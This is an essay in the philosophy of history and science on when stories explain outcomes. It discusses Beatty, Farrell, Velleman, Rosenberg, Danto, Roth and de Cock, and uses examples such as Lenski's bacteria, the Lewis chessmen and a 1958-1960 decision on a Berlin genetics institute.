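Evidence that a cause can have a certain effect doesn't show that it did in a particular case. Studies of living monkeys support Hrdy's claim that cooperative breeding makes animals more tolerant about sharing food, but they don't show that human ancestors bred cooperatively or became more tolerant. Similarly, in Beatty's story of the flatfish, the habits of living flounders are only indirect evidence of what their ancestors did.

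An added event can pass the first test without explaining much, because the easiest way to make an outcome probable is to add an event just before it. If a historian of the lost battle reports that most of the fleet had surrendered by five o'clock, the defeat becomes almost certain, but this adds little to the explanation. A good history may also include events that made the outcome less likely, such as a change of wind that nearly closed the gap in the line. Farrell allows that added events do not always raise the probability. Her own theory suggests a better version of the test, which is whether the added events deal with what made the original link unstable. In the battle, the stroke and the deputy's order are the events that do this.

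Farrell also rejects the philosopher Stuart Glennan's proposal that a narrative is just a mechanism that ran only once. She argues that an engine's mechanism is explanatory because it works the same way every time, whereas the path from the common ancestor to modern humans has no such regularity. Another philosopher, Brett Calcott, describes "lineage explanations", which show how a mechanism could have changed by small steps from one form to another. Ereshefsky and Turner put the insect wings in this category. Calcott leaves out what caused each step, including natural selection, as long as no step is too radical. Farrell answers that one needs evidence to judge whether a step is small enough, and that in human evolution changes in selection are often what connects one stage to the next.

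Her account handles the copper example well. Copper dissolves in hot, concentrated acid no matter who dropped it in or when, so the link is stable and the explanation doesn't need a story. If the museum director starts from the assistant's arrival at work that morning, the link to the ruined coin is very unstable, and the director needs a story that includes the moved labels. The first relevant cause depends on what the questioner wants to know, so the same event can require a story for one purpose and a derivation for another.

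The account also requires no view about determinism. But it has more in common with Beatty's than Farrell's criticisms suggest. A link is unstable if the same beginning could have led elsewhere in other circumstances. This is close to contingency per se, at least in the sense that doesn't require indeterminism. She also thinks something like contingency or path dependence is probably at the root of the matter.

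### The twelve flasks again

Everyone in the debate could agree, though for different reasons, that the one population of Lenski's bacteria that came to feed on citrate deserves a narrative explanation. They would disagree about whether the change deserved one if all twelve populations had acquired the ability by the same steps.

| Account | Why the actual history deserves a story | If all twelve had taken the same steps |
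|---|---|---|
| Beatty | The ability depended on an earlier change that might not have happened | Little need for a story, because the start would have settled the outcome |
| Ereshefsky and Turner | One population changed step by step towards using citrate | A story would still explain, and more steps would strengthen it |
| Currie | What the population could become depended on its own past | Perhaps still a story, because even a robust outcome can be peculiar |
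| Farrell | The same start led to a different result in eleven other flasks | No need for a story, because the link would be stable in those conditions |

The actual explanation does well on Farrell's first two tests but poorly on the third because, as Blount reports, the earlier mutations are hard to connect to the ability.

Currie's notion fits this case unusually well. An early and a late sample from the same population could sit in the same broth, both unable to use citrate, yet only the late one would have a realistic chance of evolving the ability. This difference in their potential comes from their history.

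In the imagined case, a biologist could describe the steps once and apply the description to every flask. Each population would still be a central subject with a direction of development, but none would need its own story. This favours Beatty and Farrell over Ereshefsky and Turner on what makes a story necessary. A subject and a direction help to organise a story, but a story is needed because the other flasks began the same way and turned out differently.

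## Whether stories explain or only seem to

Beatty, Farrell and the others disagree about which outcomes call for a story, but they all assume that some stories explain. Hempel counted stories as only sketches of explanations, but he thought further research could complete them. Later sceptics suspect that people accept a story because it is plausible or moving, and then mistake their satisfaction for knowledge of why things happened.

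### Bluebirds and fingerprints

Biologists call a bad evolutionary story a "just-so story". According to NCSE's *Just-So Stories*, the phrase alludes to Rudyard Kipling's 1902 book of tales such as "How the Camel got his Hump". Gould and Lewontin (1979) explain the criticism behind the phrase in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*. They argue that many biologists assume natural selection designed each trait for some purpose, and stop work once they have thought of a plausible one. If that account fails, these biologists look for another of the same kind. Gould and Lewontin object that finding a plausible story achieves little, because "plausible stories can always be told".

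"The Spandrels of San Marco" uses an experiment by David Barash as an example. He placed a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs of mountain bluebirds while the males were away. He did this three times at each nest, ten days apart, once before the females laid and twice afterwards. The first time, the returning males attacked the dummy often and their own mates somewhat less. After that they attacked the dummy less each time and almost stopped attacking their mates. Barash reasoned that a male has most to fear from a rival before the eggs are laid, because afterwards he can be fairly confident that they are his. But the males may simply have recognised the dummy. Barash could have tested this by showing it to a male for the first time after egg-laying, but he did not.

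Other biologists repeated the experiment with eastern bluebirds and found that no males attacked their mates. The females did more of the fighting, and one flew off with the head of a stuffed female. The researchers suggested, without questioning Barash's story, that eastern males might have more trouble replacing a mate and so had to treat her better. Gould and Lewontin asked what good a theory is if no careful study can count against it.

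The complaint is fair, but the same example shows that such stories can be tested. Gould and Lewontin describe an experiment that would distinguish Barash's explanation from their own, which is also a story, about a bird that inspects a dummy and remembers it. They also retell an anecdote in which the philosopher Herbert Spencer had his fingerprints taken at Francis Galton's laboratory. Spencer reasoned on the spot that the ridges must protect the delicate mouths of the sweat glands between them. Galton replied that this deserved to be true, but that the glands open along the tops of the ridges.

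A critic in Boston Review complained that Gould wanted readers to think biologists were satisfied with untested stories. Currie and Sterelny take the charge of storytelling to mean that adaptive hypotheses are idle speculation, which opens no new lines of research and discourages people from looking for any. Both versions of the charge concern what biologists do with a story once they have it.

Gould and Lewontin wanted biologists to keep using historical explanation, and they used it themselves for *Cerion*, a West Indian land snail that has a white, thick, squat shell on windy coasts. Populations have become white in at least two ways, thick in two and squat in three, and all twelve combinations occur in the Bahamas. Gould and Lewontin doubted that anyone would learn much by asking why one island's combination was a better design than another's. The populations happened to start changing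 in different directions, and each ended up with a shell that worked.

### The statue that fell on a murderer

Spencer was wrong about sweat glands, but he did propose a cause. In *Narrative Explanation*, the philosopher David Velleman (2003) argues that a story can satisfy its audience without giving a cause. In an example he takes from Aristotle, a man kills Mitys of Argos, and later, at a public spectacle, a statue of Mitys falls on the killer and crushes him. This makes a good story even if nobody pushed the statue and no spirit was taking revenge. Aristarchus proposed that the earth goes round the sun, and Copernicus proposed it again many centuries later, but that is hardly a story. The events in either pair need not be causally connected. Velleman thinks the difference is that the murder makes listeners indignant and the falling statue gratifies their indignation.

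Velleman bases a general theory of narrative on the way emotions develop over time. Fear and hope can arise without any earlier feeling, and they don't last, because fear makes people run away and hope ends in gratification or disappointment. Grief and gratification develop out of earlier feelings and are more stable. Velleman argues that a story leads its audience from an unstable emotion to a stable one. He compares this to the critic Frank Kermode's observation that people hear a clock as going "tick-tock" although it makes the same sound each time. In a story, the emotion that comes with the ending, the "tock", takes in everything before it. Someone who grieves at the end of a tragedy, for example, grieves over the hopes as well as the deaths.

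Velleman counts this as a kind of understanding, since the audience has learned how to feel about the events. The danger is that the audience "mistakes emotional closure for intellectual closure" and thinks it has learned why the events happened. This mistake can also make people credulous. It is reasonable to give some extra credence to an account that explains well. But if the death of Mitys's killer was an accident, it was a wild coincidence, which should make listeners doubt the report. Instead, they think "of course". Velleman therefore advises philosophers of law to think twice before celebrating the use of stories in court.

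He grants that audiences can avoid the mistake. One way to detect it is to give the same account to people with opposite feelings. Suppose the survivor of the lost battle tells his story first to his own side and then, as a prisoner, to the enemy. His friends go from hope to grief and his captors from fear to triumph. Both audiences learn that the deputy's order opened the gap and can work out that the line would have held if he had waited. This shared understanding can't come from their emotions, which were different. The story of Mitys does badly on the same test. A friend of the murderer would feel no gratification at the end, and he would find nothing else in the story to explain why the statue fell.

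Velleman could reply that he never denied that stories contain causal information and was asking what the story form adds to it. But his answer relies on emotions such as hope and grief, so it leaves out much of what scientists call narrative. The account of how the Hawaiian Islands formed, for example, explains why the biggest one is at the eastern end, even though few people feel hope or grief about the islands.

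### Talleyrand without beliefs

The philosopher Alex Rosenberg, in *The Trouble With Narrative History*, an essay adapted from his 2018 book *How History Gets Things Wrong*, makes a more radical objection. He accepts that historians can establish what happened and when. He thinks that they always go wrong when they turn to causes, however careful they are in the archives. His argument has four steps:

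1. Narrative history explains what people did by their beliefs and desires.
2. This assumes a common-sense theory of mind, according to which such states exist inside people and drive their actions.
3. Neuroscience has shown that nothing in the structure or working of the brain corresponds to them.
4. An explanation that cites causes which do not exist explains nothing.

A recurring example in the book is Talleyrand, who represented France at the Congress of Vienna after Napoleon's defeat. Historians have long argued about his aims. Rosenberg holds that he had none, and that his deliberations were "just one damn electrochemical process after another". Rosenberg would use evolutionary game theory to explain why the peace lasted. If each power's policy brought it the highest payoff given the policies of the others, the arrangement could persist no matter what anyone thought. He allows that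 guessing at other people's minds helped early humans hunt and share work, but this does not show that the theory behind those guesses is true.

In their review *The End of Histories?*, Imaz-Sheinbaum and Roth (2020) reply that Rosenberg has removed the events along with their explanation. A congress is a meeting that people hold for a purpose, so if there are no purposes, there was no Congress of Vienna, and a neuroscientist would have no reason to study those weeks of neural activity in particular. They compare the Congress to the backward motion of the planets, which astronomers stopped treating as a real event to explain once they accepted Copernicus.

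This comparison helps Rosenberg a little, because Copernican astronomers do explain why the planets *appear* to move backwards. He could likewise try to explain why historians seem to see a congress. Instead, he describes the powers, their policies and their peace in ordinary purposive terms and then offers a new explanation of them. He also relies on beliefs himself when he says in his essay that *The Gulag Archipelago* and *Mein Kampf* changed the world because their readers believed them.

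The same review also replies that narrative history need not depend on what people believed or wanted. Historians study the decline of the Roman Empire, which nobody planned, and they can do so only because they know how it turned out. A historian in Contingent Magazine's *Story-Shaped Things* finds Rosenberg's idea of historical narrative old-fashioned because Rosenberg is interested mainly in "movers and shakers" at decisive moments. Rosenberg partly concedes the point in an interview, 3:AM's *How History Gets Things Wrong*, where he limits his complaint to storytelling that relies on a theory of mind.

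### What the story form adds

Even if beliefs are real and the causes in a story are correct, its foreshadowing, irony and rising tension might be decoration. In *Narrative Understanding*, Prescott-Couch (2024) asks what these devices contribute to knowledge. One of his examples is *Evicted* (2016), the sociologist Matthew Desmond's book about landlords and tenants in Milwaukee. Its causal argument is short. Tenants who fear eviction don't dare demand repairs, and those who are evicted lose their possessions, have to move their children to other schools, and take whatever housing they can find, which is often expensive and in a dangerous area. Desmond makes the argument through the interwoven stories of particular people, from their first struggles with the rent to the aftermath of eviction.

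Critics complain that storytellers rarely state their causal hypotheses, compare them with rivals or say which evidence favours them. They also object that storytellers concentrate on what individuals decide, when the structure of the housing market might explain more.

Defenders usually answer that stories provide a special kind of information instead, such as what an event means, whether it is unjust, or what it is like to live through. Prescott-Couch rejects this. A writer can state what eviction means, or why it is unjust, and give arguments. It is harder to state what an experience is like, but a well-made story often keeps the reader from sharing the experience. In *Doing the Best I Can*, a study of poor fathers in Philadelphia, Kathryn Edin and Timothy Nelson describe men who are delighted to learn that their girlfriends are pregnant. The reader knows that many of them will leave,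 so can't share their delight.

His own answer is that a story changes what readers can do with information they could have got elsewhere. An encyclopedia can give a reader an explanation of the French Revolution, such as that the monarchy fell because it failed to deal with inequality. But the reader may still be unable to say how that failure led to a revolt, or what would have happened if the king had handled inequality better. Understanding requires skills like these, and they depend on how one has stored the facts. A telephone directory arranged by name is nearly useless for finding out whose number one has, but a directory with the same entries arranged by number makes this easy. Similarly, a reader who has imagined Desmond's tenants in detail may be quicker to see how a new eviction rule would affect their children's schooling.

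Prescott-Couch adds a second benefit, which he calls "skilful attunement". This means reliably having feelings and motivations that fit the situation, even when the details change. In his view, someone who learns that a friend is homeless and feels nothing has not fully understood it. Velleman's warning therefore does not trouble him much. He thinks readers gain something from a story that gives them the right feelings, even if it also gives them the false impression that they know the causes.

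That may be so, but they haven't gained an explanation. A novel could be wrong about every cause of eviction and still arouse the right feelings towards tenants. Prescott-Couch himself says that most explanations in natural science call for no particular feelings, so attunement can't be what makes the story of the Hawaiian Islands explain anything. The point about skills applies to islands as well as tenants, and it is the easier of the two to test. Researchers could give some people a story and others a diagram with the same causal information, then ask both groups what would have happened if something had been different.

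### Who carved the Lewis chessmen

None of this helps if the story is a guess, and historical stories usually contain guesses, because evidence survives for some events but not for the links between them. Currie and Sterelny defend filling these gaps, using the Lewis chessmen as an example. In the early nineteenth century, a cache of 78 medieval chessmen, most carved from walrus ivory, turned up on the Scottish island of Lewis. Nancy Marie Brown argues in *Ivory Vikings* (2015) that an Icelandic woman called Margret the Adroit made them.

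The defence begins with the well-supported claim that somebody in the Norse world carved the chessmen in the Middle Ages. The saga of the Icelandic bishop Pall mentions Margret as a skilled carver in the early thirteenth century, and archaeologists found in his tomb a fine ivory crozier that scholars connect with her. No direct evidence connects her with the chessmen, so Brown's claim that she carved them is speculation.

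Currie and Sterelny next distinguish productive speculation from idle speculation, which suggests nothing further to look for. Brown's is productive, because nobody would think of consulting Bishop Pall's saga about some chessmen from Scotland until somebody had suggested that they came from Iceland. The suggestion also makes several other questions relevant. Icelanders needed walrus ivory, and both sagas and archaeology show that they traded it from Greenland. Margret needed a patron, and Pall spent money beautifying his church. Brown thinks that a more radical bishop would not have paid for a game in which the Church has such a minor part.

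Currie and Sterelny suggest that researchers could also analyse the ivory or compare the carving with other work. Some invented figures show what such a test could do. Suppose that the chance of Margret having carved the chessmen is 0.2. If she did, there is a 0.6 chance that their ivory and style match the crozier's, and if she didn't, the chance of a match is 0.1. After a match, the probability that she carved them is

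(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.12 ÷ 0.20 = 0.6.

If they do not match, it falls to 0.08 ÷ 0.80 = 0.1. Before anyone thought of Margret, no one had a reason to compare the chessmen with this crozier.

Speculation of this kind has already proved useful in studying dinosaurs. Researchers had to speculate about a sauropod's muscles to build a computer simulation of the animal. The simulation led to a prediction about how it walked, which fossil trackways confirmed.

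A sceptic may still object that countless stories fit the surviving facts. Currie and Sterelny answer that this is true only where people know little about the period. A story about the chessmen has to fit everything historians know about the medieval North Atlantic, including its trade, its churches, and how few people could carve ivory that well. As historians learn more, fewer stories remain plausible. Currie and Sterelny also deny that a story divides neatly into events that left traces and links that somebody imagined. A fossil tooth is evidence of a giant shark only for someone who knows how teeth fossilise and what sharks' teeth look like, so even the best-supported parts of the story rest on inference. Some inferences are much safer than others, but they differ only in degree.

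Currie and Sterelny conclude that producing a coherent story under such constraints is a real achievement. By coherence they mean coherence with a large body of independent knowledge, which is much harder to achieve than internal consistency, so Farrell's reply that every hypothesis has to be coherent misses their point. How strongly this coherence supports a story depends on how many rivals it eliminates. Brown's story has not eliminated its main rival, that craftsmen in Trondheim, Norway, carved the chessmen.

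### Avalonia and the choice of a subject

Background knowledge can narrow down the stories about the chessmen, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to write about them. Turner and AboHamad (2023) argue in *Narrative Explanation and Non-Epistemic Value* that non-epistemic values typically help shape a narrative and so contribute to its explanatory force. These are values other than truth and good evidence, such as moral, political or aesthetic ones. Derek Turner applies the argument to Beatty's account and to the central-subject account, which he developed with Ereshefsky.

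One of the cases is Avalonia, a strip of crust that broke away from the ancient southern continent of Gondwana, crossed an ocean and collided with the lands to the north. Pieces of it now lie under parts of New England, eastern Canada and Britain. A geologist could instead tell much of the same history as the story of an ocean that shrank and disappeared. On Beatty's account, the geologist also has to decide which unrealised alternatives to mention. Avalonia might have stayed attached to Gondwana, or it might have broken up in other ways as it moved. The rocks don't determine which of these deserves attention, and people in Boston may care most about the alternative in which the ground under their city ended up somewhere else.

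A storyteller's values affect what a story emphasizes, but they don't decide what caused what. The enemy's historian might make his own fleet the central subject of the battle and give most of his attention to the captain who spotted the gap. He and the survivor care about different things, and both can be right. But if he said that the gap made no difference, he would be wrong whatever he cared about. A storyteller can also mislead without saying anything false. A survivor who wanted to protect the admiral's reputation could dwell on the deputy's order and leave out that the admiral had kept his plan secret.

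### Which objections reach Beatty

Even if Rosenberg's argument is sound, it does not affect most of Beatty's examples. Flatfish did not need beliefs or desires for head-raising to be a turning point in their history, and Lenski's bacteria did not need them for their history to have turning points. The battle example would need some rewording, but one could say, without mentioning anybody's mind, that no signal to wait reached the left wing and that such a signal would have kept the line whole.

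Gould and Lewontin's charge applies to Beatty's story about the flatfish if anyone accepts it merely because it is plausible. It is an adaptive story, and the evidence for the first steps is still thin. But the charge is against believing the story too soon. It leaves open the idea that a sequence of turning points would explain the eye if the sequence were real. Gould and Lewontin also share one of Beatty's complaints, that present usefulness doesn't explain how a trait arose. A museum label in Boston suggested that *Tyrannosaurus* may have used its tiny front legs to get up from the ground. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that its ancestors had longer front legs, which may have shrunk as a by-product of the growth of the head and hind legs.

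Velleman's argument comes closer to Beatty's claim, because Beatty begins from what is worth telling, and people may find turning points worth telling for emotional reasons, such as the pain of a near miss. Suppose the fleet was in such a bad position by eight o'clock that holding back the left wing would have reduced the chance of defeat only from 90 percent to 80. The survivor might regret the deputy's order as bitterly as if it had decided the battle, and his listeners might conclude that it had. Beatty can answer that what matters is how much the order changed the chance of defeat, which regret measures poorly. He then needs evidence about the alternatives, and a good story can easily make that evidence seem unnecessary.

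Prescott-Couch's question bears on the weaker version of Beatty's claim, that stories are especially good at representing contingency, because a branching tree can include the same turning points as the survivor's story. The skills Prescott-Couch describes include working out what would have happened if the causes had been different, which is what explaining consists in on Woodward's account. Beatty has a good reason for his claim if people who hear the survivor's story are better at this than people who study the tree, but not if they are merely more confident.

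## Stories told after the ending and stories told before it

The survivor of the lost battle tells his story after the defeat, and the biologists who explain the flatfish's eye already know that it moved. The philosopher Arthur Danto thought that knowing how things turned out affects even the simplest historical statements. His best-known example was "The Thirty Years War began in 1618". In that year rebels in Prague threw some of the emperor's officials out of a castle window, and the war followed. Someone who saw the men fall could not have known that a thirty-year war had begun, because its length depended on what people would do over the next three decades.

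Danto used the term "narrative sentence" for a sentence that refers to at least two events at different times but describes only the earlier one. On the day Isaac Newton was born, for example, a neighbour could have reported that his mother had a son, but not that a great scientist had been born.

More information at the time would not have helped. Danto imagined an Ideal Chronicler, who knows everything that happens as it happens, even in other people's minds, and writes it all down at once. The Chronicler's entry for that day in Prague would include the window, the fall and the rebels' thoughts, but would not identify the event as the start of the Thirty Years War. Similarly, a perfect log aboard the flagship could describe the admiral's stroke in full medical detail, but not as "the stroke that caused the fleet's defeat", because at dawn the fleet had not yet lost.

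### Explanations that need hindsight

Roth calls an explanation "essentially narrative" if, unlike the story of the burst radiator, it cannot be turned into a derivation. He thinks some narrative sentences can be explained only in this way. One of his examples is that the fortieth president of the United States starred in *Bedtime for Bonzo*. The film came out in 1951, and Roth assumes that nobody could then have predicted Ronald Reagan's election in 1980. Explaining how Reagan got from the film to the presidency therefore takes a sequence of events in which the later ones emerge from the earlier. A law cannot replace that sequence, because wars, revolutions and political careers, unlike chemical elements, do not come in standard types.

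Roth's main case is Raul Hilberg's *The Destruction of the European Jews*. Hilberg wrote that when a German civil servant put the first definition of "non-Aryan" into an ordinance in early 1933, "the fate of European Jewry was sealed". Roth rewords this as a narrative sentence, "The Holocaust began in 1933". The Ideal Chronicler could have recorded only an official drafting a regulation. Hilberg took thousands of such items, including file notes, memoranda and telegrams, and arranged them as steps in one administrative process that ended in mass murder. The historian Hugh Trevor-Roper, reviewing the book in 1962, valued this analysis of how one society set about destroying another more than the book's new information. Roth concludes that until someone had arranged the facts this way, the event did not exist in that form for anyone to explain.

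Roth uses Hilberg's case to answer two complaints about narratives. One is that they have no logical form, so nobody can check the step from the events to the outcome as they could in a derivation. Roth replies that in a case like this the sequence itself is the connection. Setting out the ordinances and memoranda in order both describes the process and justifies treating it as one event. Nobody can explain that event separately from the story, because the story specifies the event.

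The other complaint is that nobody can tell good narratives from bad if narratives have no logical form. Roth replies that historians can compare a narrative with its rivals, much as scientists choose between theories, and can also examine the order of steps within it. He admits that they have to do this case by case. Comparing narratives is harder when two historians pick out different events from the same material, because their narratives can't be combined into one larger history.

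Roth's reply about comparison is better than his reply about form. Putting events in order isn't enough to connect them, or Ada's run for the train would explain Cecilia's apples. A historian also has to show that each step made a difference to what followed, and that standard isn't specific to narrative. *What did Danto show?*, a critique of Danto and his followers, points out that Woodward's account of causation can also be used to conclude that the events in Prague caused the Thirty Years War. It can be used this way only in hindsight, but the same is true of a narrative. Danto's examples therefore show that people sometimes need hindsight to state what they want explained, but not that only a story can explain it. Gorman (2021), in *Required*, a review of Roth's later book, likewise denies that narrative explanations and narrative sentences are necessarily connected.

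### Whether later events or historians change the past

In that book, *The Philosophical Structure of Historical Explanation* (2020), Roth argues for a much larger conclusion, that there are several pasts rather than a single, fixed one, because historical events exist only under the descriptions people give them. He calls this view "historical irrealism" and adds that evidence still limits what a historian may write.

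Currie and Swaim (2021), in *Past Facts and the Nature of History*, accept that past events gain new properties but deny that historians provide them. Suppose that some lizards drift to an island and lose contact with the mainland. If their descendants diverge enough, their arrival was the start of a new species. If a volcano destroys the island first, it was not. As in a narrative sentence, the arrival gets its description from something that happens later, and it would do so even if there were no biologists. Currie and Swaim call a property of an event "dynamic" as long as it depends on something that has yet to happen, and "static" once that thing has happened. By this account, the voters of 1980, not historians, made it true that a future president had starred in *Bedtime for Bonzo*.

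Roth and the philosopher Fons DeWulf later objected that irrealism makes historical truth depend on theories and language, not on individual historians. In *Minimal Metaphysics vs. Maximal Semantics*, Swaim and Currie accept this correction but still hold that events exist independently of how people represent them, and that some narratives capture the relations between events better than others. Currie himself thinks Danto makes "metaphysical mountains out of semantic molehills", and he and Swaim suspect that their real disagreement with Roth and DeWulf is about how much language matters to philosophy.

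The realists are right about the lizards and the president. Roth's position is stronger when someone has to decide which of thousands of acts belong to one event, as Hilberg did. But even then, drawing the boundary differently does not change who signed an order or what followed from it. Beatty needs at least this much realism, because he holds that the deputy could have kept the left wing back whether or not any historian says so.

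### What the ending does to turning points

Roth also thinks that Beatty and Carrera have misunderstood their own insight that history matters when a later outcome depended on an earlier event that was not bound to happen. He points out that people recognise such an event only once they know what came of it. If the mutation that let one of Lenski's populations use citrate had led nowhere, nobody would have gone back to look for the point where the population's history could have gone differently. In his view, the unpredictability that Beatty and Carrera emphasise matters only because it shows that people could recognise the event's importance only in hindsight. Ereshefsky and Turner (2018), in *Historicity and Historical Narratives*, also say that Beatty and Desjardins pay too little attention to the fact that people know historical narratives only in retrospect.

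This is true of half of Beatty's notion. When the admiral collapsed, a doctor on board could have known that the stroke might not have happened, but not that it was a turning point in the fleet's defeat, because that description refers to the defeat itself, which was still several hours away. An event is open or not at the time it occurs, but the difference it made to the actual outcome depends on there being such an outcome. Beatty now seems to agree. In a 2024 article quoted in *What did Danto show?*, he and Roth write that narratives are especially worthwhile when nothing yet settles what an event will cause, because they convey a causal relevance that nobody could have known at the time.

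The philosopher Louis Mink raised a more serious difficulty. He criticised Gallie for describing only the naive reader, who does not know how the story ends. As Roth reports, Mink thought that knowing an event in retrospect is "categorically, not incidentally, different" from anticipating it. He held that once someone has grasped a story as a whole, looking back cancels the contingency that they saw looking forward. A first-time listener who hears that the deputy hesitated wonders what he will do, while a listener who knows about the defeat hears the hesitation as one more step towards it. If Mink is right, a finished story removes the contingency for which Beatty recommends stories.

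Mink's remark is convincing about suspense, but suspense is different from contingency. The deputy's chance to wait ended with his order, but it is still true that he had it. Someone who has lost a bet on a coin toss knows that the coin landed tails and, if coin tosses are open at all, that it could have landed heads. Learning the result does not change what was possible earlier, so a story told from its ending can report that possibility without contradiction.

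A known ending can still hide what could have gone differently, because it guides what the storyteller leaves out. The literary theorist Wallace Martin, whom Roth quotes, says of the first event in a story that "we know it was a beginning because of the end". The same is true of the events in the middle. Suppose twenty things could have gone either way on the day of the battle, and ten of them went in the fleet's favour. A survivor explaining the defeat will mostly mention the other ten. Even though everything he says is true, his listeners will hear of one misfortune after another and may well decide that the fleet never had a chance.

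Hilberg's sentence shows how a description given in hindsight can turn into a claim about inevitability. Saying that the Holocaust began in 1933 connects the ordinance with the later murders but leaves open whether people could still have prevented them in 1935 or 1938. If the fate of Europe's Jews was *sealed* in 1933, they could not have. Roth's rewording drops this stronger claim, which is the only one that conflicts with Beatty. Establishing it would take evidence about what else could have happened in the years between, not just knowledge of what did happen.

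Sideshadowing is meant to restore the alternatives that storytellers omit because they know the ending. Morson contrasts it with foreshadowing and with "backshadowing", which is foreshadowing that people read into events afterwards. The survivor would be backshadowing if he said anybody could have seen the defeat coming in the admiral's grey face. Francis Spufford's novel *Light Perpetual*, a recent example of sideshadowing described in The Hedgehog Review (2021), follows the lives that five children might have led if a German rocket had not killed them in London in 1944. Readers who know the children died can still follow those lives, which suggests that knowing an ending need not stop anyone from seeing alternatives to it.

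But a historian, unlike Spufford, has to show that the rocket could have missed. Hindsight also influences the choice of sideshadows. After a defeat, people tend to imagine the moves that would have prevented it, whether or not anyone could have made them. The best safeguard is evidence from people who did not yet know the ending. If the deputy's officers had argued at seven o'clock about whether to wait, and one of them had written down the argument at the time, the historian would have a record of the alternatives that was not influenced by the result.

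### Two plans for a Berlin institute

*Narratives of contingency as historical evidence for philosophical arguments of contingency* (de Cock 2026) examines such arguments. De Cock and Carsten Reinhardt had earlier introduced the term "narratives of contingency" for the stories people construct when they believe they face a choice between different futures. Each story connects selected past experience to a choice that somebody has to make now and to an expected future. Decision-makers use these stories to compare what would follow from each option, and historians can later reconstruct them from letters and minutes.

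De Cock wants to use this material in a dispute about whether science had to develop roughly as it did. Philosophers who think that it could have gone differently often have to imagine a whole alternative science and argue that it would have been equally successful. He thinks they should start from alternatives that people actually considered, and he sets three requirements for a case study that is to count as evidence:

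1. It must identify a juncture, a fairly short period in which the usual constraints had loosened and the people making decisions were unsure which way things would go.
2. It must name a factor that connects their decisions to a path-dependent sequence, explaining both why one path began and why it then became hard to leave.
3. It must specify the level at which the alternative existed, such as one laboratory, one institution or a whole discipline.

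He applies them to a decision that the Max Planck Society, West Germany's leading organisation for basic research, faced between 1958 and 1960. Hans Nachtsheim was about to retire as director of its genetics institute in Berlin. The society's directors served for life and had almost unlimited power over their institutes, so his successor would probably set the institute's direction for decades. Geneticists in other countries, especially the United States, were turning to the molecular study of viruses and bacteria. A commission had to decide how far the Berlin institute should follow them.

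The biochemists Otto Warburg and Feodor Lynen wanted a bacterial geneticist, Fritz Kaudewitz, as sole director. Warburg said that the genetics of mammals had produced nothing fundamentally new in thirty years and belonged in the health offices. The two men also appealed to the society's past, saying that its great discoveries before the war had come from institutes where a young man in his most creative years gave all his time to experiments. They argued that bacteria would make this possible again, because they needed fewer staff and less material than mammals. Lynen argued against any plan to combine the two kinds of genetics by citing an example from 1927, when the society's predecessor had put chemists, physicists and physiologists under one roof in Heidelberg and the teamwork everybody expected had not come about.

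Most of the commission agreed that the genetics of higher animals had fallen behind, but they told a different story about its future. They thought it would have to catch up at some point and that bacterial methods could help it do so. They also expected politicians to keep funding research into human heredity, because nuclear power and the possibility of nuclear war had made the effects of radiation on heredity a public concern. One senior member, Karl Thomas, also counted on political interest in eugenics as the welfare state grew. On this view, an institute that combined both fields would have the money as well as the new methods.

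The majority prevailed, and the commission proposed to appoint Kaudewitz jointly with Hans Grüneberg, a mouse geneticist who had fled to Britain when the Nazis came to power. But Grüneberg withdrew in mid-1960, possibly because of an apparent antisemitic incident when he presented his plans in Berlin. The commission knew of no other German-speaking mammalian geneticist whom it considered first class, so Kaudewitz became sole director after all. He quickly began to dismantle the work on mammals and people. The institute did not change course when he left for Munich in 1962. By 1964 it had "molecular genetics" in its name, and it returned to human genetics only in 1994.

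This is much better evidence for an alternative than historians usually have. The commission had voted for the combined institute, so the alternative wasn't a later writer's invention. De Cock also shows that the institute might have done useful work. British and American funders supported Grüneberg's research on mutations in mice, and he had become a fellow of the Royal Society in 1956. The alternative is also modest enough to meet Nolan's standard, since it concerns one institute over the following few years.

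One difficulty is that De Cock defines contingency from the point of view of the people involved, and people can believe that an alternative is open when it is not. If Grüneberg was never going to accept, the combined institute was impossible from the start, and the commission spent two years arguing over an option it never had. We cannot rule this out from the minutes, but he did travel to Berlin with research plans, which counts against it.

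De Cock also concludes that the institute's direction was contingent on the commission's deliberations. Yet the commission chose one direction and the institute went in the other. If Grüneberg had not withdrawn, the same deliberations would have produced a different institute, so his withdrawal is a better candidate for the turning point. De Cock treats it as merely resolving a process that was already under way. He is partly right, because the commission had narrowed the choice to two men and one refusal was enough to decide it, but neither faction had told a story in which Grüneberg declined.

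The wider history of genetics suggests that stories told in advance can also influence how events turn out. In the early 1960s European governments began funding molecular laboratories on a large scale. According to de Cock, supporters of the new field had helped bring this about by pointing to programmes in other countries, including some that did not exist yet, until officials felt that the change was inevitable and they had to catch up. Geneticists who had hoped to combine the old methods with the new gave in. One of them, Georg Melchers, the editor of Germany's main genetics journal, announced his "capitulation" and compared himself to the moderates whom the French and Russian revolutions had swept aside. De Cock's evidence is thinner here than for the Berlin institute, since he relies mainly on other historians' studies of individual places. The mechanism is still believable, and it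 can work only before the event, so a historian who calls a past change inevitable may be wrong but cannot help bring the change about.

### What a story keeps without its ending

The commission's two stories were scenarios, which describe a possible future as a connected sequence of events. Neither could explain why the institute developed as it did, because that development had not happened yet. But they contained much of what goes into a narrative explanation.

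Warburg and Lynen claimed that the institute's success depended on having a single young director, and a colleague could test this by asking what had happened at institutes with two directors. People often have good evidence for such claims about dependence before the event. The admiral's doctor, for example, could have said the night before how a stroke would affect a fleet whose commander had told nobody his plan.

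The alternatives may even be easier to find beforehand. Evans's complaint that historians have little evidence about what might have happened has less force when the options under consideration are named candidates. A decision-maker, unlike a historian, can also investigate whether an option is really open, for instance by asking Grüneberg whether he would come.

Mechanisms carry over for a different reason, which is that they are usually general enough for people to understand before they operate in a particular case. Everyone on the commission knew that a director with lifelong tenure would appoint people who shared his interests, and that the institute's direction would then be hard to change. This part of their reasoning held up, as the institute's work stayed largely non-mammalian for about thirty years, long after Kaudewitz had gone.

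Before a story has ended, nobody can describe its events by the significance that the ending gives them. While Grüneberg was presenting his plans, nobody could have described the occasion as the talk after which the institute lost its mammalian genetics. *Danto's Dialectic* quotes Danto's remark that it would be odd for a narrative sentence to take any tense but the past. A writer can get round this by composing an imaginary history, dated some years ahead, in which a narrator looks back and identifies the decisive moments. Such a history can be full of narrative sentences, but they are true only within the fiction, because the writer made up the ending that gives the moments their importance.

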